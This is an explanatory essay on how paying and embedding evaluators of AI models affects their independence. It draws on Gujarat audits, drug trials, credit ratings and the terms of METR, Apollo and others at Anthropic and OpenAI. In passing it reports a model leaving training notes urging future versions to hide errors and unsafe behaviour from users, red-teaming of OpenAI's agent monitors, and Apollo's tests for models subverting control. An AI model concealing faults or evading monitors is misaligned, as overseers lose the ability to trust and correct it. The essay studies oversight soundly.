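In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, despite several safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, reports in its summary *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit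 on average, while a full audit cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Duflo and colleagues noted in a 2012 draft that many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit business to focus on consulting.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system.

| | Old system | New system |
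|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Outside technical staff repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay depended partly on accuracy in the second year |

The repeat visits, which the researchers called back-checks, also showed which auditors had reported truthfully. The checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, they also visited a random sample of plants in the old system.

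Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. The false readings tended to be just below the limit. Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and reported pollution levels rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

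The researchers also measured pollution at every plant about six months after the last audit visit. It had fallen by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the treated group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment cannot show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the treated plants got the whole package at once. A simple inequality shows what each part might have done. Suppose that a lenient report raises an auditor's chance of being hired again by *r*, and that the repeat work is worth *V*. Suppose also that a false report comes to light with probability *q* and then costs the auditor *L*. An auditor who cares only about money will file the false report when

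*rV* > *qL*

Random assignment reduced *r* to roughly zero, since a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Back-checks raised *q*. The accuracy payments and the more generous fee raised *L*, because an auditor now had more to lose by being removed from the scheme. Central payment supported the random assignment by stopping plants from bargaining with their assigned auditor. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the accuracy payments helped on their own, but this evidence is not experimental.

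In Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited*, one of them, Nicholas Ryan, advised governments to assign auditors where they can, because letting firms hire their own encourages leniency. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors part of its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

AI evaluation differs from Gujarat's pollution audits in two ways. A second team can check a pollution reading by repeating it, but a judgment that a model is safe is much harder to check. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, so plants had a reason to respond to honest reports. If nobody can penalise a developer for poor evaluation results, paying evaluators better might make them more truthful without making the models any safer.

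### Drug companies and their trials

Medicine has far more cases, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed them in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an international network that compiles medical evidence. The review drew on 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

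| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 in 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 76 in 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship might make no difference to the findings on harms, or a large one.

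Sponsors weren't randomly assigned to trials. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect the product to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. They may also compare the product with a weak rival or too low a dose of a good one. The review can't separate these explanations.

Sloppy methods do not seem to be the cause. The industry studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than the other studies' did (risk ratio 0.83). A reviewer who only checked whether each trial followed good procedure would miss bias in the choice of question or the wording of the conclusion. An AI developer can introduce bias in the same ways when it chooses which dangers to have tested and how to summarise the results in a system card.

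### Who pays for AI evaluations?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traces the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations it covers, 68% were internal and about 166 were external. Different developers use the same outside evaluators, some of which receive money from the developers they help evaluate. The funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

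These figures cover only what the organisations disclose and what developers choose to cite. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a study that took months. The figures are good evidence that there is little outside evaluation, but they do not show that its funders changed any findings.

METR relies on donations and takes no fees from developers. It says it also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

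An evaluator needs a lot of money partly because its staff could earn high salaries at the companies it assesses. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has described having to compete with AI laboratories for talent. An evaluator will find it hard to turn down a developer's fee if it needs that money for next month's salaries, so funding from other sources helps.

### Payment without an invoice

Developers can reward an evaluator without paying a fee. In a report Huo quotes, METR disclosed that free computing power and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for strong working relationships affected how it designed the exercise, including its decision to offer companies a "silent exit option". In the inequality above, *V* can therefore be the value of being invited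 to do another evaluation.

Free tokens and access to unreleased models create different kinds of dependence. An evaluator with enough donations could pay for its own tokens, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer won't sell it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release, although AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Huo that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

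Owning a developer's shares can be a worse conflict of interest than taking a fee. A fixed fee is worth the same whatever the evaluator concludes, but an evaluator who holds $2 million in a developer's shares loses $100,000 if a damaging report lowers the company's value by 5%. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time. They could recuse themselves from assessments of that company until they can sell. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions cover both this kind of recusal and pay that depends on the outcome.

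The hope of a future contract or job is harder to deal with, because there may be nothing to disclose. An evaluator who has never discussed a job with a developer may still know that the developer pays several times as much and hires people it likes. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with regulators who take jobs at the firms they used to oversee. A ban on taking such a job for a year or two after an assessment would weaken the incentive, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career, and the field is already short of people.

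### Does philanthropic money solve the problem?

Bak-Coleman argues that funding evaluators through charities mostly hides the conflict of interest. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. One of his examples is the co-founder of Guidelight, which is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. The co-founder had advised OpenAI on policy and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its own funding sources. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an evaluator of oil companies with similar connections, and whether passing the money through a charity removes the influence.

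Public records link early investors in Anthropic to donations received by METR and Epoch AI, which both test Anthropic's models. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another METR donor. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, which gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. These investors may since have sold or given away their shares. METR's ban on gifts from employees of AI companies does not cover investors.

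Bak-Coleman expected two replies, that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their views. He answers that he is criticising the structure, which the public has to be able to trust whatever the individuals intend. These changes do reduce the conflict of interest. A donor who gives shares to a charity can no longer get rich from them. However, the charity will have more to give away if the company does well, so the people who run it still have a reason to want the company to succeed.

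Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses system safety, told Huo that people with the right expertise will probably have met those they assess. That is a good defence of hiring former employees, but it does not justify current financial ties.

A better reply is that investors who wanted to protect their shares would be unwise to pay people to look for dangers in the company's products and publish what they find. Many of these donors give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that could bias evaluators towards alarm. Bak-Coleman objects to the donors' beliefs as well as their investments, and dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". But the investments could lead evaluators to understate danger while the beliefs could lead them to overstate it, so knowing who the donors are doesn't tell a reader which way to correct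 a finding.

Donors may have more influence over which questions evaluators ask. If the same few people pay for most evaluations and worry most about catastrophes, evaluators will study sabotage more than, say, unfair hiring decisions. Evaluators with the same donors and outlook might also share blind spots, so their agreement would be weaker evidence. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint that plans for outside verification concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect the everyday use of AI.

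Bak-Coleman quotes a sensible test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. When an evaluator clears a company, a donation from one of the company's investors should lower trust somewhat. The donation should matter much less than a fee from the company itself, as long as the donor has no say over the tests or the report.

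### Five ways to pay

Each way of paying evaluators leaves somebody able to put pressure on them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can still exert pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fee with disclosure | The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else next time |
| Pooled levy | The fund | Large contributors if it is voluntary, or the fund's managers and legislators if it is compulsory |
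| Random assignment | Chance, from an approved list | Whoever approves the list, and the developer through access |
| Public funding | A public body | Politicians, through budgets and appointments |
| Philanthropy | Usually the developer and evaluator, by agreement | Donors when a grant ends, and the developer through access |

**Direct fees** are the easiest to arrange, but disclosing them doesn't stop the developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Credit rating agencies worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate bundles of loans. Duflo and colleagues cite International Monetary Fund figures showing that 80% of the bundles Standard & Poor's gave its top rating in 2005–2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009. Bad models and a housing crash also contributed to those downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite stronger evidence from Strobl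 and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

A fee set and paid in advance would stop a developer from withholding money after a bad report. New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to accept upfront payment in 2008. The evaluator could still lose the next contract, though, and the developer may have other business to offer. Accenture, for example, evaluates Anthropic from inside while another part of its business promotes Anthropic's tools. Arthur Andersen similarly audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees.

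With a **pooled levy**, developers still pay but don't choose the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company. METR's commitments in 2026 exceeded the top of that range. The fund would be voluntary, at least at first, so a company that disliked the findings could threaten to stop contributing.

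Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online posts, has a stronger version of this arrangement. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, which holds the contracts with board members. Meta therefore cannot stop paying a member it dislikes, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

Kalkar and colleagues would make the levy compulsory and give it to a fund administrator that neither developers nor evaluators help govern. One of their models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator of company auditors, because the law requires companies to pay for it. But that levy funds the regulator, and American companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Their other model is the fee that drug companies pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Congress has to renew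 those fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated with the industry over what it will deliver in return. Even a compulsory levy can therefore give the companies that pay it some influence over the people who spend it.

Random assignment does the most to break the link between a favourable report and the next job, and it works whoever pays. The pool of AI evaluators is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told Huo that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. But choosing at random between even two qualified teams would take the decision away from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues would first screen evaluators for the necessary skills, then choose among the qualified ones by rotation or competitive bidding. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its skills, but could not choose the replacement.

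Koivula and Tlaie also recommend replacing assessors after a set period. Gujarat's old system did that every three years, but its audits were still unreliable. When a plant had to change auditors, it could look for another lenient one, and the old auditor could take its reputation for leniency to other plants. Rotation works much better if someone other than the developer chooses the next assessor.

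**Public funding** frees evaluators from depending on developers or donors. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for treating tests of frontier AI as public infrastructure, with institutes legally insulated from the companies they test. A government can run the tests itself, hire contractors or give grants, which are three of the four routes to developing tests described in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* A contractor who hopes for renewal has a reason to please the agency, much as a consultant has a reason to please a company. A government that wants its national AI companies to succeed may also not welcome a report that one of them is dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators might need protection from political shifts and government salary caps.

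**Philanthropy** can provide money faster than a legislature, and grants for general support let an evaluator choose its own work. But an evaluator that relies mainly on one donor may have to cut staff if that donor loses interest. Several unrelated donors would reduce this risk and make it harder for any one of them to influence the work. Donors cannot, however, require a developer to give the evaluator access.

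The back-checks could be added to any of these arrangements. Kalkar and colleagues propose that part of the pooled fund pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto, and that an oversight body review a random sample of completed work. For AI, a second team could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, if the developer gave that team the same access as the first. This would catch wrong or overly generous scores, but it would do less to test the final judgment about risk.

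## Can evaluators working inside an AI company be independent?

For many safety questions, evaluators can now get the access they need only by working inside the company. Outsiders who send prompts to a released model cannot see how the company trained it, which stronger models its staff already use, or what its monitoring systems have missed. Inside evaluators can see much of this, but the company can steer them towards certain records or limit what they publish. Even if the company doesn't try to influence them, they may grow sympathetic to it after spending months beside the people whose work they are judging.

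METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests how much outsiders miss. Anthropic had already reported in its Haiku 5.5 system card that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The internal data make it very hard to argue that ability jumped once with no lasting change in pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this, as the newsletter writer thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

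### Examiners in banks and nuclear plants

Regulators of banks and nuclear plants have dealt with this trade-off for decades. In the United States, examiners from public agencies work year-round at the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants. The inspectors can go almost anywhere in the plant, read its records and question its staff. The commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, partly to keep inspectors from getting too close to the staff.

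Anthropic itself made the comparison with banks when it announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees were working in its offices. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic argued that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, which is why regulators place examiners inside banks. The company admitted that the comparison was imperfect.

The main difference is that a public authority chooses bank examiners, tells them what to examine and can punish a bank that obstructs them. The banks pay for much of this, but through compulsory fees to the authority. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, negotiate what the evaluators may see, and can decline to have them back. The number of people also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security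 firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process, while six people at an AI company will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

Even bank examiners with legal powers can adopt the bank's point of view. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks they oversaw, and one employee recalled seeing this happen within three weeks on the job. Evaluators inside an AI company are in a weaker position because they lack such powers and need the company's permission to be there.

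### What the companies promised and what evaluators wanted

In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. As a first step, he proposed bringing outside evaluators into the companies and giving them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control" (quoted in The Indian Express). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

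Ten days later OpenAI published four areas that it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers routinely allow this, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but the delay can also keep an awkward finding from the public until after a launch. OpenAI also wanted to agree on the scope of each assessment beforehand. An assessor who notices something odd outside that scope may have to ask before looking into it, which an employee usually doesn't have to do.

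On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on minimum conditions. More than 100 people signed it at first, and more than 200 had signed by mid-October. Some signatories run organisations that could get evaluation work, such as Transluce, although the conditions would apply to them as well as to the companies.

The signatories' first condition is that evaluators be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies may not own the evaluators, who should have no other significant commercial business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Each company should also embed several organisations and encourage them to say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

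The other conditions concern what evaluators may see and say. They should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to staff one to one and go straight to the company's board. They should publish their findings and evidence, with only time-limited redactions to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The company should not be able to punish them for an unflattering conclusion, whether by suing them or cutting off their funding.

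The exception for "intellectual property" is so broad that a company could remove most of what makes a report convincing and still claim to meet the condition.

Apollo Research approached the problem from the claims that evaluators should test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October, concerns whether a model ever tries to subvert the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

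1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring out a tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Somebody would notice if the model reasoned about it.

Each claim needs different evidence. An evaluator can test the second by experimenting on a finished model, but the first requires training data and reward records, and the third requires logs of what the model did for the company's staff. In an earlier post on assessing whole training runs, Apollo Research argued that testing only the final version will not be enough. It also wants to examine intermediate versions and how the developer responded to warning signs along the way. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to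 embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester with access to only the finished model might never have seen those notes.

The design makes clear in advance which evidence would count against the developer. It also means that evaluators may not look at anything outside the four claims, such as whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo Research's rule for its own staff is stricter than AEF-1's disclosure requirement. It bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in an evaluation of it.

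METR's proposal of 14 October was mostly about freedom to investigate and report. According to CNA, METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also argued that month that researchers studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. According to Mother Jones, this includes the training code and the company's simulation tools.

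### The terms the companies agreed to

Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. At the first, they carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The third adds access close to an employee's, and only METR has it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and announced them on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. The table compares the terms, with "unclear" where neither the companies' announcements nor press accounts of them give the answer.

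| Evaluator and company | Staff and duration | Access | Exclusions | Payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, duration unclear | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | No fee, but free use of models | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
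| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review, staff unclear | Material on the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Anything Anthropic does not choose to share | Unclear | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Unclear | Attack tests, alignment and safeguards; details under discussion in October | Unclear | Anthropic pays Accenture | More limited rights than METR's |
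| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Relevant code and data, training records, intermediate models | Other models, periods and questions; material OpenAI withholds on security, technical or property grounds | Unclear | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Intermediate models, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Other training runs | No fee, but free use of models | Unclear |
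| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | How results affect release decisions, until 2027 | Unclear | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The inner workings of models, including during training | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

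METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the Forum's conditions. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. But the arrangement excludes model architecture, which the Forum's exceptions do not cover. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work with its rivals, though it says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. The exclusion could matter a good deal, because a model's architecture partly determines whether the model reasons in text that people can read. An evaluator testing Apollo's fourth claim would therefore want to know about the architecture.

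Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR isn't really independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the same AI safety movement. Bak-Coleman also worries about this shared outlook, which the terms of access can't change. But there is some sign that METR had not simply absorbed its hosts' views. In November, it treated the employees' 12-fold productivity estimate as very weak evidence, because staff had answered informal polls with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

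SecureBio's position is much weaker, because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it needs time to learn whether newer partners can keep secrets and have the necessary skills, and that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. Those concerns justify checking a draft for secrets, but not requiring approval for everything else in the report.

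### Accenture's other business

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

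The direct payment would not by itself break the Forum's conditions, which rule out payment only if it depends on the findings. The joint business group almost certainly does break them, because they also rule out other significant commercial business, and this is a very clear case of it. The group also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own requirements, which *Clubic* summarizes as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has said that a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for the work.

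Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. His staff may well be honest and good at finding flaws, but Faculty's parent company, Accenture, helps sell Claude. If the evaluators found that Claude was unsafe for large businesses, they would be telling Accenture's customers not to buy it. A rule separating them from Accenture's salespeople would help with daily pressure, but both groups would still have the same owner. Their work is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, which is extra expertise for the developer, than to an independent check.

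Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks similar. Its researchers will help debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff. thezvi says this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that has discussed selling itself to the developer has a conflict of interest for as long as a new offer is possible.

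Apollo and Transluce do better on ownership, though Apollo's long collaboration with OpenAI is a milder problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the pilot builds on joint work that tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. Apollo therefore knows where to look, but might find it harder to conclude that the joint work missed something.

OpenAI meets the condition that several organisations take part better than it meets the others. But its four assessors mostly examine different things, so they will have few chances to disagree. For example, Apollo could find no subversion while Transluce finds gaps in the alignment tests, and both could be right. To get the benefit the Forum intended, OpenAI would have to let two teams judge the same claim separately.

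### Who controls the report?

The companies and evaluators argued about publication for weeks. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the sources said that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

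Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

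Both replies are compatible with much of what the sources said. Anthropic admitted that it had approval rights in some cases. OpenAI described what it wanted in October, but it had held broader powers a few months earlier. METR (2026) disclosed in a June post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text.

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with information at the strictest level visible only to a closed group inside METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the material of the team embedded there. This protects Anthropic, but it also prevents most of METR's experts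 from checking their colleagues' reasoning before publication.

### What a veto does to a favourable report

A favourable report can still be evidence that a model is safe despite a veto, depending on how the company and the evaluator behave. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator would clear 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A favourable report then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5.

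Now suppose the company can veto reports and blocks every unfavourable one. If readers know that the evaluation took place, a favourable report still multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 4.5, because it would have appeared with or without the veto. The absence of a report divides those odds by eight, because it occurs for one in ten safe models and eight in ten unsafe ones. To draw that conclusion from a missing report, readers must also know when to expect it. A company can prevent this by keeping the evaluation secret or saying that the review is still going on.

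The larger harm comes from vetoes the company never has to use, because an evaluator who wants the report published will write one the company can accept. Suppose half of the unfavourable reports become mild enough to read as favourable. A safe model then gets a favourable report 95% of the time and an unsafe one 60% of the time, so a favourable report multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only about 1.6. Since no report has been suppressed, readers can't notice that one is missing.

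Evaluators feel this pressure even without a formal veto. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research said they had changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected what they wrote and redacted.

### Redactions that readers can see

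A narrow right to redact is much less harmful than a veto, because the company can remove facts but has to leave the conclusion. Readers then know what the evaluator thinks but not all of the reasons. Since they cannot test the argument, they have to judge the evaluator's record and motives.

METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic was largely of this kind, and METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. METR reported seeing no evidence of major obstacles that would stop progress over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this. A reader who disagrees with METR about, say, whether a shortage of computing power will slow progress therefore cannot find out which of them has overlooked something. METR also said that its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the work and that it had little confidence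 in the conclusion, which is useful to know because readers have so little else to go on.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said this assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The assessment is therefore a poor guide to how often Anthropic will use its right to redact under the October terms, which limit that right to narrow categories fixed in advance.

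It also matters whether the evaluator may disclose redactions. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI, attacking its system for monitoring its own AI agents. They were always escorted and used devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organisations had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose what it removed. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether it is complete. METR's right at Anthropic to dispute a redaction in public solves this problem, provided METR is willing to use it even if that displeases Anthropic.

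Apollo's agreement with OpenAI falls between these two. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential to the pilot. OpenAI can still withhold evidence that supports a conclusion. It has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, but outsiders would have trouble checking this, since an unfavourable document can also contain trade secrets.

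### What employees say

OpenAI has a separate rule for what evaluators learn from talking to its staff. Apollo cannot publish such information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a decent argument for the rule. An employee can be mistaken or repeat gossip about someone else's project, and publishing the remark in a report would give it far more weight than it deserved. An attested statement also commits the company, which can't later blame a misinformed engineer if the statement is false.

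But once OpenAI attests to something, it becomes the company's claim, and the evaluator adds little. The rule also lets OpenAI control findings that outsiders can get only by talking to people. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team ignored a warning during a training run. Apollo could look for the warning in the records, but it can see only those for agreed models and periods. If the relevant record is not among them, the finding depends on OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refused, readers could not tell whether the engineer was wrong, the details were secret, or the company's lawyers were cautious.

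The rule does less damage if evaluators can talk to many people and use what they hear to decide which records to request. Apollo will have trouble doing that too, because OpenAI selects which employees it can speak to, although Apollo may suggest names. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone with a serious worry is unlikely to raise it under those conditions, especially since OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers over information sharing. The private interviews METR proposes would remove this problem, and Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues partly addresses it.

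### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Several AI safety researchers said that it had not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio that the scopes of the assessments were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages matter because people write to colleagues about problems long before they put them in a formal document, and often never put them in one.

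*thezvi* adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He quotes one of the dismissed researchers, Mikita Balesni, who said that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Balesni said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a grievance against the company, but the published terms support his main point. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

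OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assessment, said it was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also tied the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement AI companies signed in September.

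Ahmad is right that the access is deep in places. Few outsiders have seen intermediate versions of a leading model, the rewards it received in training and the records of what monitors caught. METR can also set its own priorities within its chosen training run and follow up on what it finds, so it may learn more there than from a shallow look at everything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". That is a fair summary of the pilots, and considerably less than Altman promised. The lack of an agreed standard explains why the details took time, but not why the access fell short of the promise. Anthropic had no standard either, and a month earlier it still gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk teams.

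### What evaluators have found from the inside

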